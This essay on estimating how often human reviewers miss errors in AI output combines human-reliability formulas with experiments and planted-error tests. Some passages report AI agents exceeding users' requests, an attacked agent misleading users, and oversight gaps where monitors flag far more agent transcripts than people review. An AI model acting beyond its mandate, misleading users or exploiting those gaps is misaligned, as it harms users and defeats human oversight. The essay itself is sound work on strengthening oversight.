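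The 55% isn't a measure of automation bias alone, because the first group saw neither the user's instructions nor the agent's earlier steps. Adding that evidence cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, to 32.5%. The remaining errors include those of people who relied on the agent too much and people who couldn't piece together a log of up to 12 steps. Organising the same facts better may have reduced errors further, but that difference could be due to chance.

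Giving reviewers like the first group the missing evidence would probably help more than warning them about automation bias. A risk analyst should use these reviewers' observed miss probability directly, because a multiplier would capture only the small part of the problem that the aid's influence adds.

### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work with its programming agent, which asks permission before it acts. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers approved it 86.4% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 84% to 88%.

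That rate may be too high for ordinary work, because the testers had no code of their own to protect. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Nobody can say how much of the 86.4% is automation bias without a group that judged the same commands outside a coding session. The miss probability would be 86.4% whatever that group's result, but the multiplier and c would change. If the group had missed 10% of the commands, the multiplier would be 8.6 and c would be 0.85. If it had missed 80%, the multiplier would be 1.08 and c would be 0.32.

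Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The miss probability rose by a factor of only 1.14, from 0.83 to 0.95, while the catch rate fell by about 70%. People don't forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like, so fatigue or habit is a likely cause. Alternatively, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

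Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and let 116 through. The testers had caught six of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 (15%). A person reviewing what the check let through would therefore add little, even if its verdict didn't influence them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. The rate ranged from 21% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, and excluding it lowers the overall rate to 32%.

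In a second group, a model handled eight of the harmless actions by itself, so reviewers should have refused seven of the ten remaining prompts. They still approved 46.1% of those seven. Sparing reviewers the routine cases evidently didn't make them stricter, though there were so few prompts that reviewers may not have had time to tire of them.

The highest miss rate comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an AI agent that misled them because of a simulated attack. Only 8.6% noticed. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, which is another reason not to assume a lower miss rate for professional reviewers. The researchers took care not to make participants suspicious, so the study may be closer to everyday use than an experiment in which half of the requests are unsafe.

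### Approval rates are not error rates

The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts can't establish whether users read them or how often they miss a dangerous one. Users approve 97% of the prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, which may be true. But suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and users reject 300. They may have rejected all 100 dangerous prompts or none of them, so the miss probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

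A change in the approval rate is hardly more informative. If 1% of requests were unsafe, the rates Hossain and colleagues measured imply that people with the short description would approve about 91% of all requests and people with the full log about 87%. Nearly all of that drop would come from people refusing more harmless requests, even though the probability of missing an unsafe one would fall from 0.55 to 0.33.

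The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. This doesn't show that they are better at catching errors in plans, because people can reject a sound plan when they prefer another. Likewise, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions.

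Approval rates also leave out the actions that nobody reviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

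A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If a quarter of wrong actions occurred in sessions where nobody was asked to approve them, and reviewers missed 40% of the rest, the overall miss probability would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55.

### AI-written code

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they demand more evidence before approving code from an AI than from a person. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block a change written by an AI, compared with 19.4% for one written by a person.

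Experiments give less evidence of this caution. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested whether 385 developers would accept a proposed revision labelled as human or AI work. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the results, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of an AI label on the ratings that 447 Microsoft engineers gave to code. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, so a more sceptical workforce might react differently.

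Neither experiment compared people who had wrong AI output with people who had none, so neither gives a multiplier. Butler and colleagues used three code samples with known bugs, but they analysed ratings and the number of comments rather than the share of bugs found. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty code. The researchers later required at least one comment, but a required comment doesn't show that the reviewer found the bug.

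*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the aid drew their attention to particular places and helped them find more minor problems, but not more serious ones. It didn't save time either. The result for serious problems is an average, so the aid could have helped people find some serious bugs and made them miss others by directing their attention elsewhere.

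### Legal and public decisions

The experiments on legal and public decisions in Romeo and Conti's review had mixed results on whether automation bias occurs. In a study of judgements about a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But three other studies found no automation bias. In one, 124 police officers judging burglary, robbery and stabbing scenarios mostly accepted recommendations that matched their own view. The other two were on teachers' contracts and mental health triage.

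These three studies point instead to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. Romeo and Conti question that explanation and suggest that the results may have more to do with how people's trust in AI develops. In the dependence model, a reviewer who accepts only what they already believe has a c near zero, so the miss probability is just the unaided error probability on the same cases, which could still be high. If the officers and the AI share a prejudice about which suspects are dangerous, the officers will approve the errors that review is most needed to catch.

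The review doesn't pool the 35 studies into one error rate. Pooling would be difficult because most of them count agreement with wrong recommendations, while others measure how often people switch answers or how much weight they give to advice. One study of personnel selection is useful for choosing performance shaping factors (PSFs). In that study, telling people that the AI could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The second result supports a multiplier of 1 for accountability.

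### Slow technical review

Reviewers of a nuclear safety case may have months, whereas most of the people in these experiments had seconds or minutes. Stein argues that this changes the risk but doesn't remove it. Reviewers with more time can reason more carefully, several layers of review give more chances to catch an error, and having to write justifications forces people to engage with the evidence.

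Experiments partly support the first of these points. In two studies that Romeo and Conti describe, people with more time to decide were less influenced by the AI's suggestion. The written justification helps only if the reviewer does the reasoning, since a report that repeats the AI's argument looks just as thorough as one the reviewer reasoned through.

Stein sets four dangers against these advantages. Reviewers get used to an aid that is nearly always right and begin to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. When submissions are long and dense, reviewers are tempted to leave the reading to the aid. Staff who no longer practise manual review lose the skill to do it. Reviewers at each layer may also assume that the work has been checked at another.

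Dependence between reviewers could cancel much of the benefit of having several layers. Suppose three reviewers would each miss 45% of the aid's errors on their own. If they fail independently, 9% of the errors get past all three. If THERP's high dependence applies between successive reviewers, the second and third each miss 72.5% of the errors that reach them, and 24% get past all three.

For important findings, Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. Romeo and Conti's evidence suggests that people who do this may cling to a wrong first answer, or become too trusting of an AI that has agreed with them.

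Stein draws on evidence from medicine, aviation and missile defence, and gives no measured error rate for slow technical review. Anthropic's experiment measured something like habituation in the decline from 17% to 5%, but only within single sessions of approving commands. An analyst who applies an error rate from such tasks to safety reviewers doesn't know whether it is too high, because the reviewers have time to think, or too low, because they may have stopped checking over months of work.

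## What does a full calculation give, and how can it be checked?

A full calculation predicts that the reviewer in the running example will miss about 98 of the aid's 200 errors, with a plausible range of 56 to 137. An analyst who leaves out automation bias would predict 20. An organisation can narrow the range by planting known errors in its reviewers' normal work and counting how many they miss. With 200 planted errors, the estimate is usually within about six percentage points of the reviewers' true miss rate for errors of that kind.

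### From baseline to uncaught errors

The aid makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong. A reviewer working alone errs on 10% of cases overall, but that rate may differ on the 200 cases the aid gets wrong. It might be 25% if those cases are also hard for people, or 5% if the aid's mistakes are mostly obvious. An analyst with no data on those cases can treat every value from 5% to 25% as equally likely.

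The dependence model is the best choice here because it carried over from one experiment to another better than the multipliers did. It needs a value for c, the chance that the reviewer's check fails outright. The experiments give values from about 0.15, for Jabbour's clinicians with biased AI, to about 0.65, for the wrong directives in Skitka's first study. If the workplace clearly resembles one of the experiments, the analyst should favour values near that experiment's. Otherwise, the analyst can reasonably treat every value in the range as equally likely.

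Few adjustments have enough data to support them. The aid is right 98% of the time, more often than Skitka's was, so reviewers may check it less. But no experiment shows how much to raise c at that level, so the analyst should leave c unchanged and state that the result may be too low. The multiplier for accountability is 1. Training justifies a lower c only for wrong advice, and only if the reviewers were trained like Skitka's students.

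On average, c is 0.40 and the unaided error probability is 0.15, so the miss probability is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.49,

which is 98 of the 200 errors. When both inputs vary over their ranges, 90% of the results fall between 56 and 137. Even if the miss probability were known exactly, chance would typically shift the count in a batch of 200 by about seven.

The range depends on a judgement about which experiments are relevant, and it may be too narrow. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If they would have missed less than 60% of those commands outside a coding session, their c was above 0.65.

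### Which assumption matters most?

An analyst who picks one experiment and one formula can get very different answers. This table shows the predicted number of uncaught errors for a reviewer with an unaided error probability of 0.10:

| Evidence | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Dependence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical meta-analysis | 25 | 30 | 57 |
| Skitka's omission errors | 272, which is impossible | 142 | 90 |

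The lowest prediction, 25, comes from the risk ratio of 1.26, and the highest possible one, 142, comes from the odds ratio of 22. These two predictions differ in both evidence and formula. Switching from the clinical evidence to Skitka's raises the odds-ratio prediction from 30 to 142, but raises the dependence model's prediction only from 57 to 90.

Ratios depend so heavily on the choice of experiment because the unaided error rates of the clinicians (42%) and the students (3%) are both far from the reviewer's 10%.

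Once the analyst has chosen a dependence model, the estimate depends far more on c than on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.10, raising c from 0.15 to 0.65 increases the number of uncaught errors from 47 to 137. With c at 0.39, raising the baseline from 0.05 to 0.25 increases it only from 84 to 108. About 92% of the variance in the full calculation comes from c, so better data on how reviewers perform alone would barely narrow the range of estimates.

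*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted checks on US food aid payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, then tries 60% and 100%. At 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target if reviewers check only the AI's flags, and 24 reach it if ordinary review is added. These percentages describe how well reviewers act on correct flags. To cover automation bias, an analyst would also have to vary how often reviewers find the errors that the AI doesn't flag.

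### What can an analyst report?

Before estimating anything, the analyst can give the reviewer no credit at all and assume that all 200 errors get through. If the organisation can tolerate that, it doesn't need a miss probability. If it can't, the analyst could report something like this:

About 1% of recommendations will end in an uncaught error, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 1.4%. The estimate comes from experiments on other tasks. If the aid had no influence on reviewers, the figure would be about 0.2%.

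The results from other formulas should go beside this estimate rather than be averaged with it. Averaging 25, 90 and 142 would hide that the three figures come from conflicting assumptions.

Whether the spread in the estimates matters depends on the decision. If the organisation can accept 150 uncaught errors per 10,000 recommendations, the system passes under every estimate in the table except the impossible one. If it can accept only 20, the system fails under all of them. With a limit of 100, the answer depends on c, so the organisation needs its own data to estimate it.

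### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the miss probability directly by attaching wrong output from the aid to cases whose right answers it knows. It mixes these cases into the normal flow of work, counts how many the reviewers let through, and withdraws them before anyone acts on them. The analyst then needs no multiplier or baseline.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend using cases that reviewers haven't seen before and that someone else has verified. They also want testers to record how often reviewers reject correct output. They combine the two rates in d′, the measure from signal detection theory:

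d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct output rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct output has a d′ of 2.2. Another who also catches 70% but rejects 20% of correct output has a d′ of only 1.4, although both have a miss probability of 0.30. In an example by Gan and Gan, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25.

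The test should also cover errors that never reach a reviewer. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws throughout the work of AI companies' internal AI agents, then counting those that get past both automated monitors and people. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, so most problems could get through even if reviewers caught every error they saw. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review this work.

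### How many planted errors are enough?

If reviewers miss 60 of 200 planted errors, the estimated miss probability is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032,

or about 3 percentage points. Smaller tests are much less precise:

| Planted errors | Missed | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 60 | 18 | 30% | 20% to 42% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
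| 800 | 240 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

A perfect score can be weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss errors. Reviewers who miss 5% of errors still have about a 5% chance of catching all 60 planted errors in a test (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046), so the 95% upper bound on the miss probability after no misses in 60 is close to 5%. When there are no misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so showing that the miss probability is below 1% takes a perfect score on about 300.

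Showing that a problem exists takes far fewer audits than estimating how often it occurs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 25%. But 17 audits would give only a rough estimate of that rate. Four failures, for example, would be compatible with a rate from about 10% to 47%.

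These intervals assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely, but some reviewers miss far more errors than others. Suppose ten people each get 20 planted errors, and misses cluster within individuals as strongly as in Skitka's second study. The standard error for those ten people's average miss rate is still about 3 percentage points. If the organisation wants to predict how newly hired reviewers will do, the standard error is nearly 9 points, because it has tested only ten people.

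### Combining a local test with published results

When a local test is small, the analyst can combine it with the published experiments through Bayes' rule. The full calculation supplies the prior, which is what the analyst believes before the test. Its average and spread are about the same as if the organisation had already planted 14 errors and reviewers had missed seven. (In statistical terms, the prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 7.) To update it, the analyst adds the new results to those imaginary ones. After 60 misses in 200, the miss probability is

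(7 + 60) / (14 + 200) = 0.31.

| Local test | Estimate from the test alone | Estimate with the prior | 95% interval with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 6 missed of 20 | 30% | 38% | 23% to 55% |
| 60 missed of 200 | 30% | 31% | 25% to 38% |
| 0 missed of 60 | 0% | 9% | 4% to 17% |

The published experiments noticeably affect the result of a 20-error test but have almost no effect on the result of a 200-error test. This is appropriate because those experiments involved other people doing other work.

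The last row shows no misses in 60 planted errors, which has a probability of about one in a million under this prior. Such a surprising result suggests that either the prior is wrong for this workplace or the planted errors were too easy, so the analyst shouldn't simply report 9%. Finding out which explanation is right would be more useful than averaging the prior with the test result.

### Lessons from airport screening

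Airports have for years used threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported something suspicious, the system immediately revealed whether the threat was planted.

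This study is a precedent for the method, but not for the error rate. Its X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so automation bias did not cause the screeners' misses.

Planted threats were easier to find than real objects. Screeners caught roughly 90% of the planted images, but 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them in nearly 1,200 covert tests. They missed about twice as large a share of the real items. If the same were true in the running example, a 30% miss rate on planted errors would mean a true miss probability of 60%, and 120 of the aid's errors would get through instead of 60.

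The scores were still useful for comparing people, since screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But each screener had to see about 125 planted images for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, and 481 for 90%.

Reviewers may also recognise a planted error as a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way, such as a gun lying where no one would hide it. The figure was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners can also recognise a test when they have seen its image before. A screener who worked at Buser's airport for the full four years would have seen about 2,800 planted images on average, mostly from two libraries of about 1,000 each. The US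 Transportation Security Administration's page *Covert Testing* describes a system with tens of thousands of images and regular updates.

Covert tests with real objects can have the same problem. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that staff at one airport reused the same test bag, and that at another the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. Testers from headquarters consistently found lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers did. An organisation that plants errors should therefore vary their form and have outsiders write them.

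### When the test changes the reviewers

Planting errors makes the aid seem less reliable. In the running example, planting 200 errors among 10,000 recommendations doubles the number of errors, so the aid appears to be right about 96% of the time instead of 98%. On the invented curve used earlier to relate miss probability to apparent reliability, that lowers the miss probability from 0.48 to 0.36. The test would then find a lower miss rate than reviewers had before it started.

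*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar response in an AI model checking another AI's drafts. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence about people. But people in visual search studies are less likely to detect rare targets, and airports plant fake threats partly to counter this.

If the organisation plants errors permanently, the lower miss probability is real and the test also serves as a safety measure. For a one-off test, it can plant errors at a lower rate over a longer period. At 20 per 10,000 recommendations, apparent reliability barely changes, but planting 200 errors takes 100,000 recommendations.

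Another side effect, which Buser and colleagues mention, is that screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat. Reviewers who learn that a suspicious case isn't a test could likewise let a real error through, so they should still finish checking the case.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A planted-error test measures only the kinds of error that the testers include. Omissions are particularly hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, points out that nothing in a legal draft reveals a precedent that the AI failed to mention. The lawyer has to redo the research to find it.

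Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. People might struggle with different errors, but a test without deletions could overstate any reviewer's accuracy.

Organisations can compare how often reviewers miss planted errors with how often they miss natural ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording the defects in AI-generated work, whether a person had reviewed it, and how long each defect took to come to light. Suppose reviewers caught 55 defects and another 45 surfaced after review. The miss probability is then at least 45%, and higher if other defects never surface. If a test with planted errors gives 20%, the planted errors are probably too easy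 to catch.

### Is a rough number worse than none?

A multiplier such as 4.5 may come from students watching simulated gauges, even though it looks like a measurement of the task being assessed. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that many conventional HRA methods lack a strong data basis, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The methods' developers told Baweja and colleagues that multiplying the factors together is also largely a convention. Adding a new factor with a weak basis could make the final figure look more scientific without making it more accurate.

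Leaving automation bias out of a risk model amounts to assuming that its multiplier is 1, which the experiments contradict. In the running example, that assumption gives 20 uncaught errors, fewer than any estimate in the earlier table.

Williams considers how often people catch wrong output the most critical rate, but finds no body of evidence on it for legal AI. Without that rate, the New York court rules and the guidelines rely on training, checklists and careful review. They therefore treat review as sufficient protection, although nobody knows how often it works.

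The objection is a good reason not to use a single multiplier, especially one from an experiment with a very different baseline. It also rules out using these estimates to choose between two similar systems, since a difference between 90 and 98 uncaught errors would be meaningless. But it doesn't justify a multiplier of 1, and it is a much weaker objection to a range with a stated source.

Analysts can also test such estimates against people's actual performance. In an older study for the NRC, researchers used an HRA procedure to estimate error probabilities for critical tasks in nuclear operators' simulator examinations, then compared the estimates with the results. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 tasks, or 1.1%. The study did not assess whether operators perform the same way in a real accident, and planted-error tests have a similar limitation.
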